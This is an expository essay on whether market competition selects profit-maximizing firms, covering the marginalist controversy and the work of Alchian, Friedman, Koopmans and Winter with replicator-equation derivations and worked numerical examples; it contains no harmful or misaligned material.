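# Market selection arguments: does competition produce behavior that looks rational?

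## What a selection argument claims and what it needs

In a selection argument, we infer how survivors behave from the conditions they had to meet to survive. The usual version in economics is that unprofitable firms shrink or close and profitable ones grow, until the firms still in business behave as if they were maximizing profit, whatever their managers intend or understand. According to *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), most economic models assume that competition eliminates agents who cannot maximize profit. Similar reasoning now appears in debates about AI systems, with training and commercial competition as the selection process.

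### The dispute over what firms do

The argument took its modern form in a 1940s dispute over the theory of the firm. In that theory, a firm expands output until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue, and hires until one more worker would bring in no more than the wage. Economists called this approach marginalism because it compares the effects of small changes, such as one more unit or worker. It assumes that firms maximize profit, meaning that they choose the available action with the highest profit, or the highest expected profit when outcomes are uncertain.

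Some economists then asked businessmen how they made decisions. As Mongin recounts in *The Marginalist Controversy* (1997), the Oxford economists Hall and Hitch questioned 38 firms for a 1939 study and found that a high proportion priced by "full cost", meaning that they estimated their average cost at some normal level of output and added a percentage margin. Hall and Hitch held that this rule of thumb could maximize profit only by accident, and that producers could not know their demand curves. Their sample was small and unrepresentative, but the finding was awkward for the theory that firms maximize profit.

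A minimum wage introduced around 1940 raised labor costs in the American South relative to the North, yet employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South. Richard Lester, an American labor economist, used a questionnaire to find out how companies reacted when their relative costs rose. Most often they tried to produce more efficiently. The next most common responses were, in order, introducing labor-saving devices, trying harder to sell, and changing the product's price or quality. Cutting output and employment, the adjustment competitive theory predicts, came last. Lester also took the efficiency gains as a sign that firms had been missing profits before wages rose. He concluded in 1946 that the data cast doubt on marginalism as a whole.

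Fritz Machlup answered the same year. He objected that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers. He also argued that the findings counted at most against the textbook model of short-run profit under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could accommodate them. Full-cost pricing, for instance, might sometimes help hold a cartel together. Finally, he argued that a theory can be useful even if it doesn't describe how people actually decide. A theory of how a car overtakes a truck would have the driver estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, though an actual driver just sizes up the situation and goes.

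Twenty years later Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, explained a part of the analogy that he thought readers had missed. If fog comes down, the theory predicts slower traffic and more accidents, but not that any particular driver will slow down. With only a few cars on the road, it may fail altogether. On this view, price theory can predict which way the price of cotton textiles will move when wages rise, but not what a given corporation will charge.

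Machlup gave two reasons why an industry with effective competition could behave as though its firms did the calculation, even if hardly any of them do. First, the industry contains so many firms that only some need to react as the theory posits. Second, newcomers press profits down to the normal level, so a firm earning less than the obtainable maximum is, in economic terms, making a loss. The second reason is a brief selection argument. Armen Alchian had already built a whole analysis on selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), and in a footnote he offered it as a way to handle the facts in dispute between Lester and Machlup. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on economic method also drew many of its ideas from the controversy and, according to *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009), played a major role in resolving it.

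The outcome of the debate is less clear than the textbooks suggest. According to Mongin, most American economists considered the matter settled in marginalism's favor after a 1953 conference. The main report there showed that profit margins rose and fell roughly with demand over the business cycle, which fits the theory, but it did not test whether they moved by the amount the theory requires. Machlup called the debate a draw, though he had more reason than most to declare victory.

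### Three conclusions that people run together

One conclusion that people draw from selection is about individual survivors: each of them acts like a maximizer. An as-if maximizer is an agent whose observed behavior matches that of a maximizer, whatever produces the behavior. A firm that prices by full cost can be one. Mongin cites a formula from Joan Robinson's analysis of monopoly, which holds at the price that maximizes profit:

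$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{e}$$

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 3, the profit-maximizing price is 1.5 times marginal cost. A firm with a constant cost per unit would charge exactly that price if it added 50 percent to cost because its founder always did. Nobody could tell from its prices alone that it had never estimated a demand curve.

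A stronger conclusion is that each survivor is an internal optimizer, meaning a system that represents a goal, compares possible actions against it and picks the best one it finds. The firm with the inherited markup is not one, and this matters when demand changes. Suppose the elasticity falls to 2. The best price is now twice marginal cost, and a firm that calculates its price will move there once it notices the change. The rule-following firm stays at 1.5 times marginal cost and, if demand has the same elasticity at every price, forgoes about 11 percent of the maximum profit. Its earlier record was good evidence only of how it would perform in the selecting environment, the range of conditions under which the survivors were tested. The same problem arises in arguments about whether training produces AI systems that optimize internally, because good performance under training conditions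 doesn't by itself show how a system chooses its actions.

A firm whose managers optimize need not look like a profit maximizer from outside. Machlup discusses models in which managers maximize sales, subject to earning a satisfactory profit. Such managers may calculate very carefully but will still choose a larger output than the one that maximizes profit.

Biologists draw a related distinction between the ultimate cause of a trait (why selection favored it) and the proximate mechanism (what produces it in the organism). *A Tale of Two Classics* applies this distinction to economics and argues that Friedman's defense of the maximizing firm is a case of "naive adaptationism". According to the paper, a thorough evolutionist may start from the hypothesis that selection shaped a trait, but then tests it, keeps rival explanations open and also studies the mechanism. Hall, Hitch and Lester were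 asking about the mechanism in firms.

The conclusion Machlup cared about is that prices and quantities in the market as a whole move as a theory of maximizers predicts. This can be true even when no firm maximizes. Suppose wages rise and every firm keeps its old ratio of workers to machines. Firms that happen to have a lower ratio now have a cost advantage and take business from the others, so the industry comes to use fewer workers per machine even though no firm has changed its ratio. Alchian used this case to argue that questionnaires cannot settle whether marginal analysis is valid.

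That argument is a good reply to the answers Lester collected from managers. It is a much weaker reply to his employment figures, because those describe whole industries, which is the level at which the theory is supposed to work. Mongin makes a similar point about Machlup's appeal to method, noting that Lester and the Oxford economists had questioned, among other things, the predicted direction of change itself.

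### Four ingredients

Each of these conclusions requires selection to have had a large effect, which is possible only where there is variety, a criterion of success, retention, and enough time in a stable environment.

A selection argument first needs variety, because competition can select only among behaviors that some firm has tried. If the best markup is 100 percent and every firm in the industry adds 50, bankruptcies will not raise the markup. Firms must also differ in something that affects the result. If they have different logos but the same pricing rule, there is no variety in pricing to select from.

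The criterion of success is whatever determines who grows and who shrinks. For firms it is usually profit, and the argument must show that the behavior in question affects profit. This reasoning can easily become circular. Machlup called competition effective when it continually pushes profits down to the minimum tolerable level, and he conceded that this defines competition by its effect rather than by a condition that one could check independently. Under this definition, effective competition leaves no room for goals other than profit almost by construction. How many firms face such competition remains an open question, and Machlup thought that very many do not.

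Retention is whatever keeps a successful way of behaving in place, or copies it, long enough for selection to act on it. In biology, heredity does this. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) defines a replicator as an object that can reproduce itself "with hereditary stability", and the stability matters as much as the copying. A firm that picks its markup at random every month may make a large profit in March and use it to expand, but it will pick at random again in April, so its growth does not make the March markup more common.

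Selection also needs time because its effects accumulate gradually, and the behavior that was profitable last year has to stay profitable while they do. The amount of time needed can be calculated.

### How fast selection works

Sort the firms in a market into types by how they behave, and let N<sub>i</sub> be the total sales of type i. Suppose these sales grow at the rate f<sub>i</sub>, which we can call the type's payoff:

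$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = f_i N_i$$

Let x<sub>i</sub> be the type's share of the market, its sales divided by everyone's. Total sales grow at the average of the payoffs, weighted by share, so the share grows at the difference:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

This is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. According to the survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), Taylor and Jonker introduced it to describe how animal behavior evolves, and Schuster and Sigmund named it. The equation for shares follows exactly from the growth in each type's numbers. *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) derives it for competing types of tumor cells, and the algebra is the same whatever is growing. Applying the equation to firms, however,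 requires the substantive assumption that higher profit leads to faster growth, which does not hold for a firm whose owners take the profits out.

To compare two types, divide the equation for each by its own share and subtract. The population average appears in both and cancels, as in the similar derivation in *Equilibrium and Competition in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026):

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_i}{x_j} = (f_i - \bar f) - (f_j - \bar f) = f_i - f_j$$

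The logarithm of the ratio of two shares grows at the difference of the two payoffs. If that difference is a constant s, the ratio itself grows exponentially:

$$\frac{x_i(t)}{x_j(t)} = \frac{x_i(0)}{x_j(0)}\,e^{st}$$

If firms with a better pricing rule start with 1 percent of the market and grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they need about 230 years to reach half the market. The ratio of their share to everyone else's has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/0.02 years. If the gap is 10 points, it takes about 46 years.

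| Growth gap per year | From 1% to 10% of the market | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 120 years | 230 years | 340 years |
| 5 points | 48 years | 92 years | 136 years |
| 10 points | 24 years | 46 years | 68 years |

A lead of 2 points a year is a considerable advantage, and few industries keep the same technology and customers for two centuries. More than half of the wait passes before the better firms have a tenth of the market. An economist who studied the market after a hundred years would find the inferior rule in use almost everywhere and might well conclude that competition had selected it.

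*Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) notes that when payoffs are constant, only the type with the highest payoff survives in the long run. With two types, the only resting points are then a share of zero and a share of one. But the equation never creates new types, so a rule that no firm uses stays at a share of zero, and the surviving rule is the best of those present at the start.

Varying payoffs slow selection further, because market share depends on the gap accumulated over the years. Suppose the better rule gains 2 points in half of all years and loses 1 point in the other half. The average gap is half a point, so the rule takes about 920 years to grow from 1 percent to half the market. If the losses match the gains, the rule makes no lasting gain in market share.

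Bad luck that strikes every rational agent at once can eliminate them all, not just delay selection in their favor. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* gives the example of passengers choosing between two ferries, one of them well maintained. The rational passengers all board that one, which is the right choice for each of them, while the irrational ones may board either. If the good ferry has a 1 percent chance of sinking on each crossing, the chance that it sinks at least once in a hundred crossings is 63 percent. When it sinks, every rational passenger dies, and the only survivors are the irrational ones who took the other ferry.

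Imperfect retention has a different effect, since it can halt selection partway. Let x be the share of the better type, and suppose that each year a fraction m of that share slips back to the worse rule, perhaps because new managers do not understand why the old ones priced as they did. The equation for two types becomes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x(1-x) - m\,x$$

Growth stops when 1 − x, the share of the worse type, equals m/s. With slippage of 1 percent a year, the worse rule keeps half the market indefinitely if the gap is 2 points, and a tenth if it is 10 points. *Equilibrium and Competition in Evolutionary Dynamics* analyzes a more general model, in which types receive inflows from one another and decay at different rates. The better type outgrows its rival without limit if its payoff advantage exceeds the rival's largest inflow as a proportion of the rival's size, plus any amount by which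 the better type decays faster. Slippage between pricing rules does not meet this condition, because the inflow of lapsed firms keeps growing relative to the worse type as that type shrinks.

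## Survival by positive profits: Alchian's argument of 1950

The replicator equation describes how fast a more profitable type of firm spreads, whether or not any firm knows which type that is. Alchian argued that firms usually cannot know, and that telling them to "maximize profits" therefore gives them no guidance. He argued that economists can still predict how an industry will respond to a change in wages or taxes.

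### Why firms cannot simply maximize

Alchian took the problem from Gerhard Tintner, an econometrician whose papers of the early 1940s he considered the only really damaging attack on the standard theory. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. Suppose a firm can launch product A, which is equally likely to make $300,000 or lose $100,000, or product B, which is equally likely to make $50,000 or $90,000. Each product has an even chance of turning out to be the more profitable one, so neither is "the maximum" until the results are in.

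The usual remedy is to maximize expected profit, the average over the possible outcomes, which is $100,000 for A and $70,000 for B. Alchian rejected this because it ignores the spread of outcomes. The rule is clear but may be bad advice, since a firm with only $50,000 in reserve that launches A will go bankrupt half the time.

Alchian had met the same difficulty in his own work. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) recounts that he worked in the late 1940s for RAND, a research organization that served mainly the US Air Force. There he tested formulas that use the number of airplanes already built to predict how much labor the next one will need. Their average error was 25 percent for a run of 1,000 planes. He concluded that such estimates can settle a choice between two programs only if the programs differ by more than the likely error.

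### Selection without foresight

Alchian looked at firms' results instead of their decisions. Firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that suffer losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. This standard, viability, is much weaker than profit maximization, because a firm can meet it by doing better than its actual rivals. Alchian wrote that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than careful ones who gather facts.

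Alchian treated beating one's rivals and making a profit as a single requirement for survival, but a firm can do one without the other. When demand is strong, the second-best firm may be profitable too, and in a dying industry even the best may not be.

To isolate the effect of selection, Alchian first imagined people with no foresight at all. Thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that soon only that road will have traffic. The travelers still driving may look wise, but they picked the right road by luck. In his phrase, the environment has "adopted" them, though they did nothing to adapt to it. If the gas is then moved to another road, travelers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

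In Alchian's analogy, travelers stranded on a road without fuel can move again if fuel is later supplied there. A bankrupt firm usually can't resume business so easily, so after one round of selection an industry may have no firms left that behave in the way later conditions favor. And if no traveler chose the road with fuel in the first place, all traffic would stop. Alchian thought that random behavior could supply enough variety to include the best actions, just as someone will pick the winner in all eight races if enough people bet at random. But with eight horses in each race, it takes about 17 million random bettors to produce one such winner on average.

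One might also ask why Alchian's travelers, who stand for firms, don't consult the economist. The economist mostly makes comparisons, such as that expensive labor favors firms with few workers per machine. He can know this without knowing whether wages will rise next year, which a manager choosing equipment today needs to know. This answer is only partial, because once wages have risen, the manager can reason just as the economist does.

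Alchian used the wage case against Lester's questionnaires. To illustrate it, suppose two firms each make 1,000 units a week, and a worker and a machine each cost $1,000 a week. Wages then rise by 20 percent.

| | Workers | Machines | Cost per unit before | Cost per unit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 | 20 | $40 | $44 |
| Firm B | 30 | 10 | $40 | $46 |

If the price settles at $45, A makes $1 per unit and B loses $1. Suppose B closes and a second firm like A takes over its sales. The industry now employs 40 workers instead of 50 and has one worker per machine instead of 1.67, though neither firm changed its methods. The "representative firm" has changed, a term Alchian took from the economist Alfred Marshall and used for a set of averages over all the firms in an industry.

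The prediction depends on the firms' initial costs, however. If a better location had given B a cost of $37 before the rise, its cost afterward would be $43, still below A's, and B would keep taking business from A. Alchian acknowledged that our confidence in predicting the effects of a minimum wage or a tax should depend on how close firms were to the best arrangement before it.

### How long luck can last

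Alchian argued that a firm could last for generations by luck rather than skill, using a thought experiment from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. According to Alchian, a "hundred-odd" pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, "a dozen or so" would be playing after a thousand.

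We can check this. With a fair coin, the chance that two players have never been level during n tosses equals the chance that they are exactly level at toss n (for even n), which for large n is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

Ten years of play is about 105 million tosses, so the chance is about 0.000078, or 78 pairs in a million. After a thousand years, it is about 8 in a million. Alchian's figures are a little high for people who toss every day of the year. If they played about 220 days a year, the figures would be 100 and 10.

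| Time played | Pairs still playing | Chance that such a pair lasts another year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,700 | 5% |
| 1 year | 246 | 71% |
| 10 years | 78 | 95% |
| 100 years | 25 | 99.5% |

The last column shows that the longer a pair has played, the safer it is. This is because the pairs that last are those in which one player has built up a big lead, and it takes a long run of bad luck to lose it. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the players are learning something.

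Alchian concluded that a firm's survival for a century tells us nothing until we know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. He even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than chance would produce, rather than more. Some of his followers have been less careful. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use his argument to suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may actually make them more efficient. They write that "their very persistence argues strongly for that conclusion", but persistence alone cannot support it.

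Long survival is still evidence of viability. Borel's game is fair, but if the coin went against the winner of the first toss 51 times in 100, all million pairs would almost certainly be finished within a week. So a firm that has made very many small bets over a century has probably not been at a steady disadvantage. Its survival doesn't show that it did as well as it could have.

### Imitation and the nearsighted grasshopper

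After showing what selection could do without foresight, Alchian reintroduced purposeful behavior. Managers who cannot calculate the best action can still see which firms succeed, and they copy what those firms have in common. On this account, conventional markups and standard accounting ratios are rules that firms adopted by copying past successes. The pricing habits that Hall and Hitch found would therefore have a sensible origin, though the people who follow them may give different reasons.

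Alchian doubted that "full-cost pricing" was a rule a firm could follow. Average cost depends on how much the firm sells, so if customers buy less than expected, the cost per unit rises and the planned margin shrinks or disappears. He compared using the rule to trying to control a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle.

Imitation also produces novelty, because firms copy imperfectly. A firm that misunderstands its rival may stumble on something better, which others then try to copy. Firms also innovate deliberately. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

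Alchian also considered trial and error, the other kind of purposeful behavior, and denied that it reliably leads to the best action. It can do so only if a firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and can reach the best position by steps that never leave it worse off. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a shop might do well with low prices and no service, or even better with high prices and expert staff, but lose money at every stage in between. If it changes a little at a time and keeps only the changes that increase its profit, it will stay where it is.

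When conditions keep changing, even the first requirement fails. A firm whose profits rise after it changes its advertising cannot tell whether the advertising or the market caused the rise. Alchian concluded that "trial and error becomes survival or death" for the individual firm, which learns only whether the result was tolerable.

Alchian also distinguished how likely a behavior is to succeed from how often firms try it. Both affect how common the behavior is among survivors. If 1,000 firms adopt a rule under which a tenth of firms survive, and 10 firms adopt a rule under which four-fifths survive, the survivors will be 100 firms with the worse rule and 8 with the better one, so an economist who assumed that the more common rule was better would be wrong. Alchian also warned that economists "may be pushing" their luck in arguing that firms will converge on the action perfect foresight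 would have chosen.

### From viable firms to optimal ones

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish the argument, soon made a stronger claim. He wrote in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position will survive in the long run. Economists could then predict "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits" (quoted in Luo 2009, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*).

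Whether this follows depends on what happens to the price. Suppose the best firm in an industry can make a unit for $10, counting a normal return to its owners as a cost, while the others need $11. At a price of $12 they all survive. If the best firm expands, or others enter that can match it, the price may fall to $10, at which point every firm with higher costs loses money. The standards of "positive profits" and "maximum profits" then select nearly the same firms. But this requires that somebody has found the $10 method, that its users can grow enough to supply the market, and that conditions stay the same in the meantime. If nobody has found it, competition lowers the price only to $11. Alchian had already considered the argument that perfect competition makes the two standards equivalent, and thought it relied on "a very implausible assumption".

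Luo proves a version of Enke's claim in a mathematical model. One firm enters the industry each period, whether or not there are profits to make, picks an output level at random and keeps to it. Firms leave when their accumulated profits turn negative. As long as entry continues, new output pushes prices down, and firms with a poorly chosen output level or high costs run out of money. If each firm is tiny relative to the market and entry is cheap enough, then after enough time the survivors very likely produce close to their most profitable output, with the most efficient technology and in the most favorable market conditions.

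No firm in this model is rational, so it is a good demonstration that selection alone can produce behavior that looks rational. But Luo assumes that in every period there is some chance, however small, that a nearly ideal firm will enter, and he allows the process as much time as it needs. Firms also never change their output, which makes retention perfect. Real industries may meet none of these conditions.

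Milton Friedman dropped most of Enke's qualifications in his 1953 essay. He wrote that a firm's behavior could come from habit, chance "or whatnot", but that the firm would prosper and expand if its behavior happened to be consistent with maximizing returns, and would tend to lose resources if it wasn't. "The process of 'natural selection' thus helps to validate the hypothesis", he concluded. His argument leaves out firms that fall short of the maximum but still make money, which are the ordinary survivors in Alchian's account. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which quotes the passage, calls Alchian's version much milder.

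Economists nevertheless came to call the claim that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms "the Alchian thesis". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objects that Alchian carefully and clearly rejected it. Levallois instead reads Alchian as holding that, given enough time, only maximizers remain in an industry. This reading has some support, since Alchian wrote that survival conditions may push firms "toward the unknowable optimum". But firms can move toward an optimum without reaching it, and Alchian's remarks about convergence favor Kay's reading.

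### How much of the argument is biology?

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian and others for using biological analogies in the theory of the firm. She complained that these analogies suggest explanations that "do not depend upon the conscious willed decisions of human beings" (quoted in Liberty Matters, 2017). Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that she thought an analogy can explain something only if the two cases have enough in common. In her view, firms and organisms did not, because people run firms on purpose and usually for profit.

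She also objected on political grounds that talk of natural laws made the growth of firms look natural, even inevitable, and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she cited a remark attributed to John D. Rockefeller that compared the growth of a large business to the breeding of a splendid rose, which requires sacrificing the early buds around it. Levallois connects this concern with her life at the time, when she became secretary of a fund to defend Owen Lattimore, a colleague at Johns Hopkins whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of being a Soviet spy.

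Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's own statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". Alchian weakened his claim in 1982 when, as Levallois reports, he told a conference that he had simply applied "the well-known evolutionary theory" and that the result had become a classic.

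Alchian seems to have had the stronger argument on the substance of this exchange. His examples of the travelers, the coin tossers and the two firms facing higher wages require only that the members of a group differ and that some fail a test, so they don't depend on biology. He also included human purposes, since a large part of his paper is about imitation and innovation. But he said little about how people discover something worth imitating, which Penrose considered central to what a theory of the firm should explain.

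Levallois argues that Alchian's analysis was mainly statistical. Alchian had learned statistics from a teacher who knew Ronald Fisher's work well, and Fisher had recast natural selection as a theory about whole populations. Alchian also compared firms to atoms, which do not know the laws of physics. A physicist can predict a gas's pressure without predicting any molecule's path, and similarly an economist might predict an industry's average labor-capital ratio without predicting what any manager will do. In a 1949 letter to Friedman, who refereed the paper, Alchian named both statistical mechanics and biology as sources of his method.

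According to Levallois, Alchian's argument mirrors Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", in which evolution uses up the differences in fitness within a population and then comes to rest. The replicator equation gives a simple version. If each type's payoff f<sub>i</sub> is constant, the average payoff changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

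The right-hand side is the variance of payoffs across the market. Variance is never negative, so the average payoff never falls. The variance reaches zero when all the remaining firms earn the same payoff, which may be mediocre.

The comparison with molecules also leaves out retention. A gas molecule's speed can change at every collision without affecting the physicist's prediction, but selection among firms depends on their behavior persisting. Imitation, which Alchian named as the counterpart of heredity, explains how a practice might spread between firms. But as Levallois notes, Alchian did not make clear what keeps a firm's own behavior the same over time, and both Penrose and the economist Sidney Winter thought this a serious weakness.

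## Koopmans and Winter: the selection process must be modeled

Alchian, Enke and Friedman described selection in words but did not model how firms with particular rules of behavior grow, shrink and go bankrupt, so nobody could check whether the maximizers would survive. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to inferring maximization directly from selection. Winter (1964) built such models in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* and found that Friedman's conclusion holds only under strict conditions.

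### Koopmans's objection

Economists had defended the assumption that firms maximize profits by arguing that firms that don't will lose money and eventually fail. Koopmans argued that if this is the reason to believe in maximization, theory should "postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". He added that selection implies maximization only "in certain circumstances" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*).

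Koopmans's objection concerns where a theory should start, and it is compatible with firms maximizing profit. A theory that starts from selection has to derive maximization, and the derivation shows where maximization should and shouldn't occur. We would expect it most where entry is easy and nobody rescues failing firms. Restaurants should therefore come closer to maximum profit than a protected electricity monopoly, a difference that a theory assuming maximization would not predict.

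Starting from maximization also leaves out the decades that selection may take and what happens to prices during that time, because the standard theory describes only the end of the process. Suppose again that the best method costs $10 per unit and everyone else's costs $11. Until the firms using the best method can supply the whole market, customers pay about $11, and those firms earn profits that, in the theory, competition has already removed.

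The selection process may also never reach the end state. Blume and Easley separate the claim that non-maximizers disappear from the claim that the market then behaves as standard equilibrium theory predicts. They read Koopmans as doubting the second claim, and confirm his doubt with a model in which only maximizers survive but prices need not settle.

### What persists in a firm

Selection can work only if something about a firm stays the same while it grows or shrinks. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces this point to Penrose, who objected that competition cannot be relied on to eliminate badly adapted firms if firms behave at random. Winter accepted the criticism and responded by distinguishing a firm's actions from its "rule of action". An action is what the firm does on a given day, such as making 200 units. A rule determines which action the firm takes in given circumstances,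 such as a formula for setting prices or a policy on investment. Rules tend to last even as actions change with circumstances.

The distinction creates a difficulty for Friedman, because the market selects firms only by their actions. If a firm's rule would give terrible results at a price that never occurs, that flaw doesn't reduce its profits.

In Winter's model, as Tokumaru describes it, profitable firms grow by reinvesting, firms that lose money shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The process ends in a "selection equilibrium", where every remaining firm breaks even. Non-optimizing rules can survive there alongside the optimizing one.

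To see how, suppose that a plant costs $100 a day to keep open, including a normal return to its owners, plus q² dollars to make q units. Its average cost is lowest at 10 units a day, where it is $20. Three firms own one plant each and follow different rules:

| Rule | Output at a price of $20 | Daily profit | Output at a price of $24 | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most profitable output | 10 | $0 | 12 | $44 |
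| Always make 10 units | 10 | $0 | 10 | $40 |
| Make just enough to bring in $200 | 10 | $0 | 8.3 | $31 |

At $20 all three firms take the most profitable action, so selection doesn't favor any of them. Selection resumes if demand rises and the price goes to $24, but the firm that always makes 10 units earns only $4 a day less than the maximizer. As the firms use their profits to open more plants, the price falls back toward $20 and the differences in profit disappear again. The maximizing rule will have gained some market share, but the other two will still be in use.

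### What else the argument assumes

Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that in his early models Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to assumptions about several issues Friedman had not mentioned. One obvious candidate is the assumption that profit leads to growth. Suppose firm A earns 12 percent a year on its capital and pays three-quarters of that to its owners, while firm B earns 8 percent and reinvests it all. A grows at 3 percent a year and B at 8 percent, so B doubles in size relative to A every 14 years. Selection here favors the firm with the thriftier owners, although its methods are worse. Friedman did acknowledge that "resources from the outside" could keep an unprofitable firm going. If a government supports an airline for decades, the airline's survival reflects the government's budget far more than how well the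 airline sets fares.

New firms can keep a bad rule in use even if every firm that uses it fails. If 20 firms using a money-losing rule enter an industry each year and last four years on average, about 80 of them will be in business at any time, which is a fifth of an industry of 400 firms. Their output also lowers the price, so well-run firms earn less and expand more slowly. In Luo's model, steady entry eventually supplies a nearly ideal firm, but it also keeps bringing in poor ones, and how common they are depends on how fast they fail.

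Selection also works only if the conditions that tested a rule recur. Suppose one method of production costs $600 a day plus $2 per unit, and another costs $100 a day plus $7 per unit. A firm that sells 150 units a day does better with the first method, at $6.00 per unit against $7.67. If it sells only 60, the second is better, at $8.67 against $12.00. A long boom would therefore leave an industry full of firms badly placed for a slump. Selection can also cause the change itself. If firms using the first method multiply until each sells fewer than 100 units a day, the second method becomes cheaper.

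The most profitable rule may depend on market conditions, a problem Nelson and Winter later listed among the "less obvious snags" for evolutionary defenses of standard theory. Penrose had made a related objection in 1952. According to Tokumaru, she argued that firms respond to uncertainty partly by trying to change their environment, for instance to make it more predictable. To predict which firms will survive, economists would then have to foresee all the reactions that follow a change, and she thought they knew far too little about those reactions.

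Finally, as Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), the population has to include some maximizers. This condition is hard to meet because a firm can choose only among methods it knows how to use. In a 1967 talk, reissued as *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (2004), Winter complained that standard theory divides methods of production into possible and impossible ones and assumes that firms know the possible ones perfectly. He thought that real firms know methods to varying degrees. A manager who orders the factory to "follow production plan B-17" will get roughly what he expects. When a president asks the research director whether advances in cryogenics could make popsicles cheaper, nobody can say when the request will produce a usable method or what that method will be. Two firms in the same industry may therefore both calculate correctly and still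 choose different methods, because they know how to do different things.

### Firms that search only when dissatisfied

A model can supply the missing variety by letting firms look for new rules. Winter (1971) took this approach in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Firms that satisfice keep a rule as long as its results satisfy them, and otherwise search for another. Winter proved a theorem connecting this behavior to the outcome of a competitive industry, in which the price equals the lowest attainable average cost and no firm earns more than a normal return.

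Competition can fail to select the lowest-cost method if firms search only when they are losing money. Suppose there are three methods of production, with unit costs of $12, $11 and $10. Twenty firms use the $12 method, many others use the $11 method, and nobody has yet found the $10 one. When the price falls below $12, the twenty firms start losing money and search. Suppose each search has a 1 percent chance of finding the $10 method and otherwise finds the $11 one. The chance that all twenty firms miss the $10 method is then 82 percent. If they do, the price settles at $11, every firm breaks even and stops searching, and the industry stays with the $11 method.

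This is why the "innovating remnant" in Winter's title matters. Some firms have to keep searching when the others are content. If five firms each search once a year with the same 1 percent chance, one will find the $10 method after about 20 years on average. As that firm expands, the price drops below $11 and the others start to lose money. They then have to search too, and either find the $10 method or shrink until they close.

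The price will reach $10 and stay there only if several other conditions hold. Firms must be able to find the best method by searching. Those that find it must keep it, so even the restless ones have to compare a new method with their current one before switching. Profitable firms must expand and unprofitable ones contract, and each firm must be too small to keep the price up by holding back output. Demand and costs must stay the same until the process is finished, which could easily take decades in this example.

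These conditions are demanding, though they don't require any firm to know what the best method is. Winter's theorem therefore supports a restricted version of Friedman's claim. Winter's article then turned to what he called Schumpeterian competition, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which firms compete by introducing new products and methods. The last condition fails there, because the best method may change before the previous one has spread. Blume and Easley point out that in the version Nelson and Winter later published, prices are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, which guarantees that one type of firm is always the fittest.

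### What counts as maximizing

In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) observed that Winter's critique was less well known than the Friedman essay it answered. He used later work in evolutionary theory to re-examine the conditions under which selection would favor maximizers. He also extended the critique by arguing that "maximizing" has no obvious or simple meaning in an evolutionary setting.

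In the example of the three plants, the firm that always makes 10 units is maximizing at a price of $20 if the word describes its action, but not if it describes its rule. Calculation also costs money. If the first firm has to pay an analyst $5 a day to work out the best output, it loses $5 a day at a price of $20, while the firm with the fixed output breaks even. At $24 it still earns less, $39 against $40. Selection would then remove the only firm that does what the textbook describes. The firm with the fixed output is at most an as-if maximizer, even though its rule saves the cost of deciding, because it has never considered that cost.

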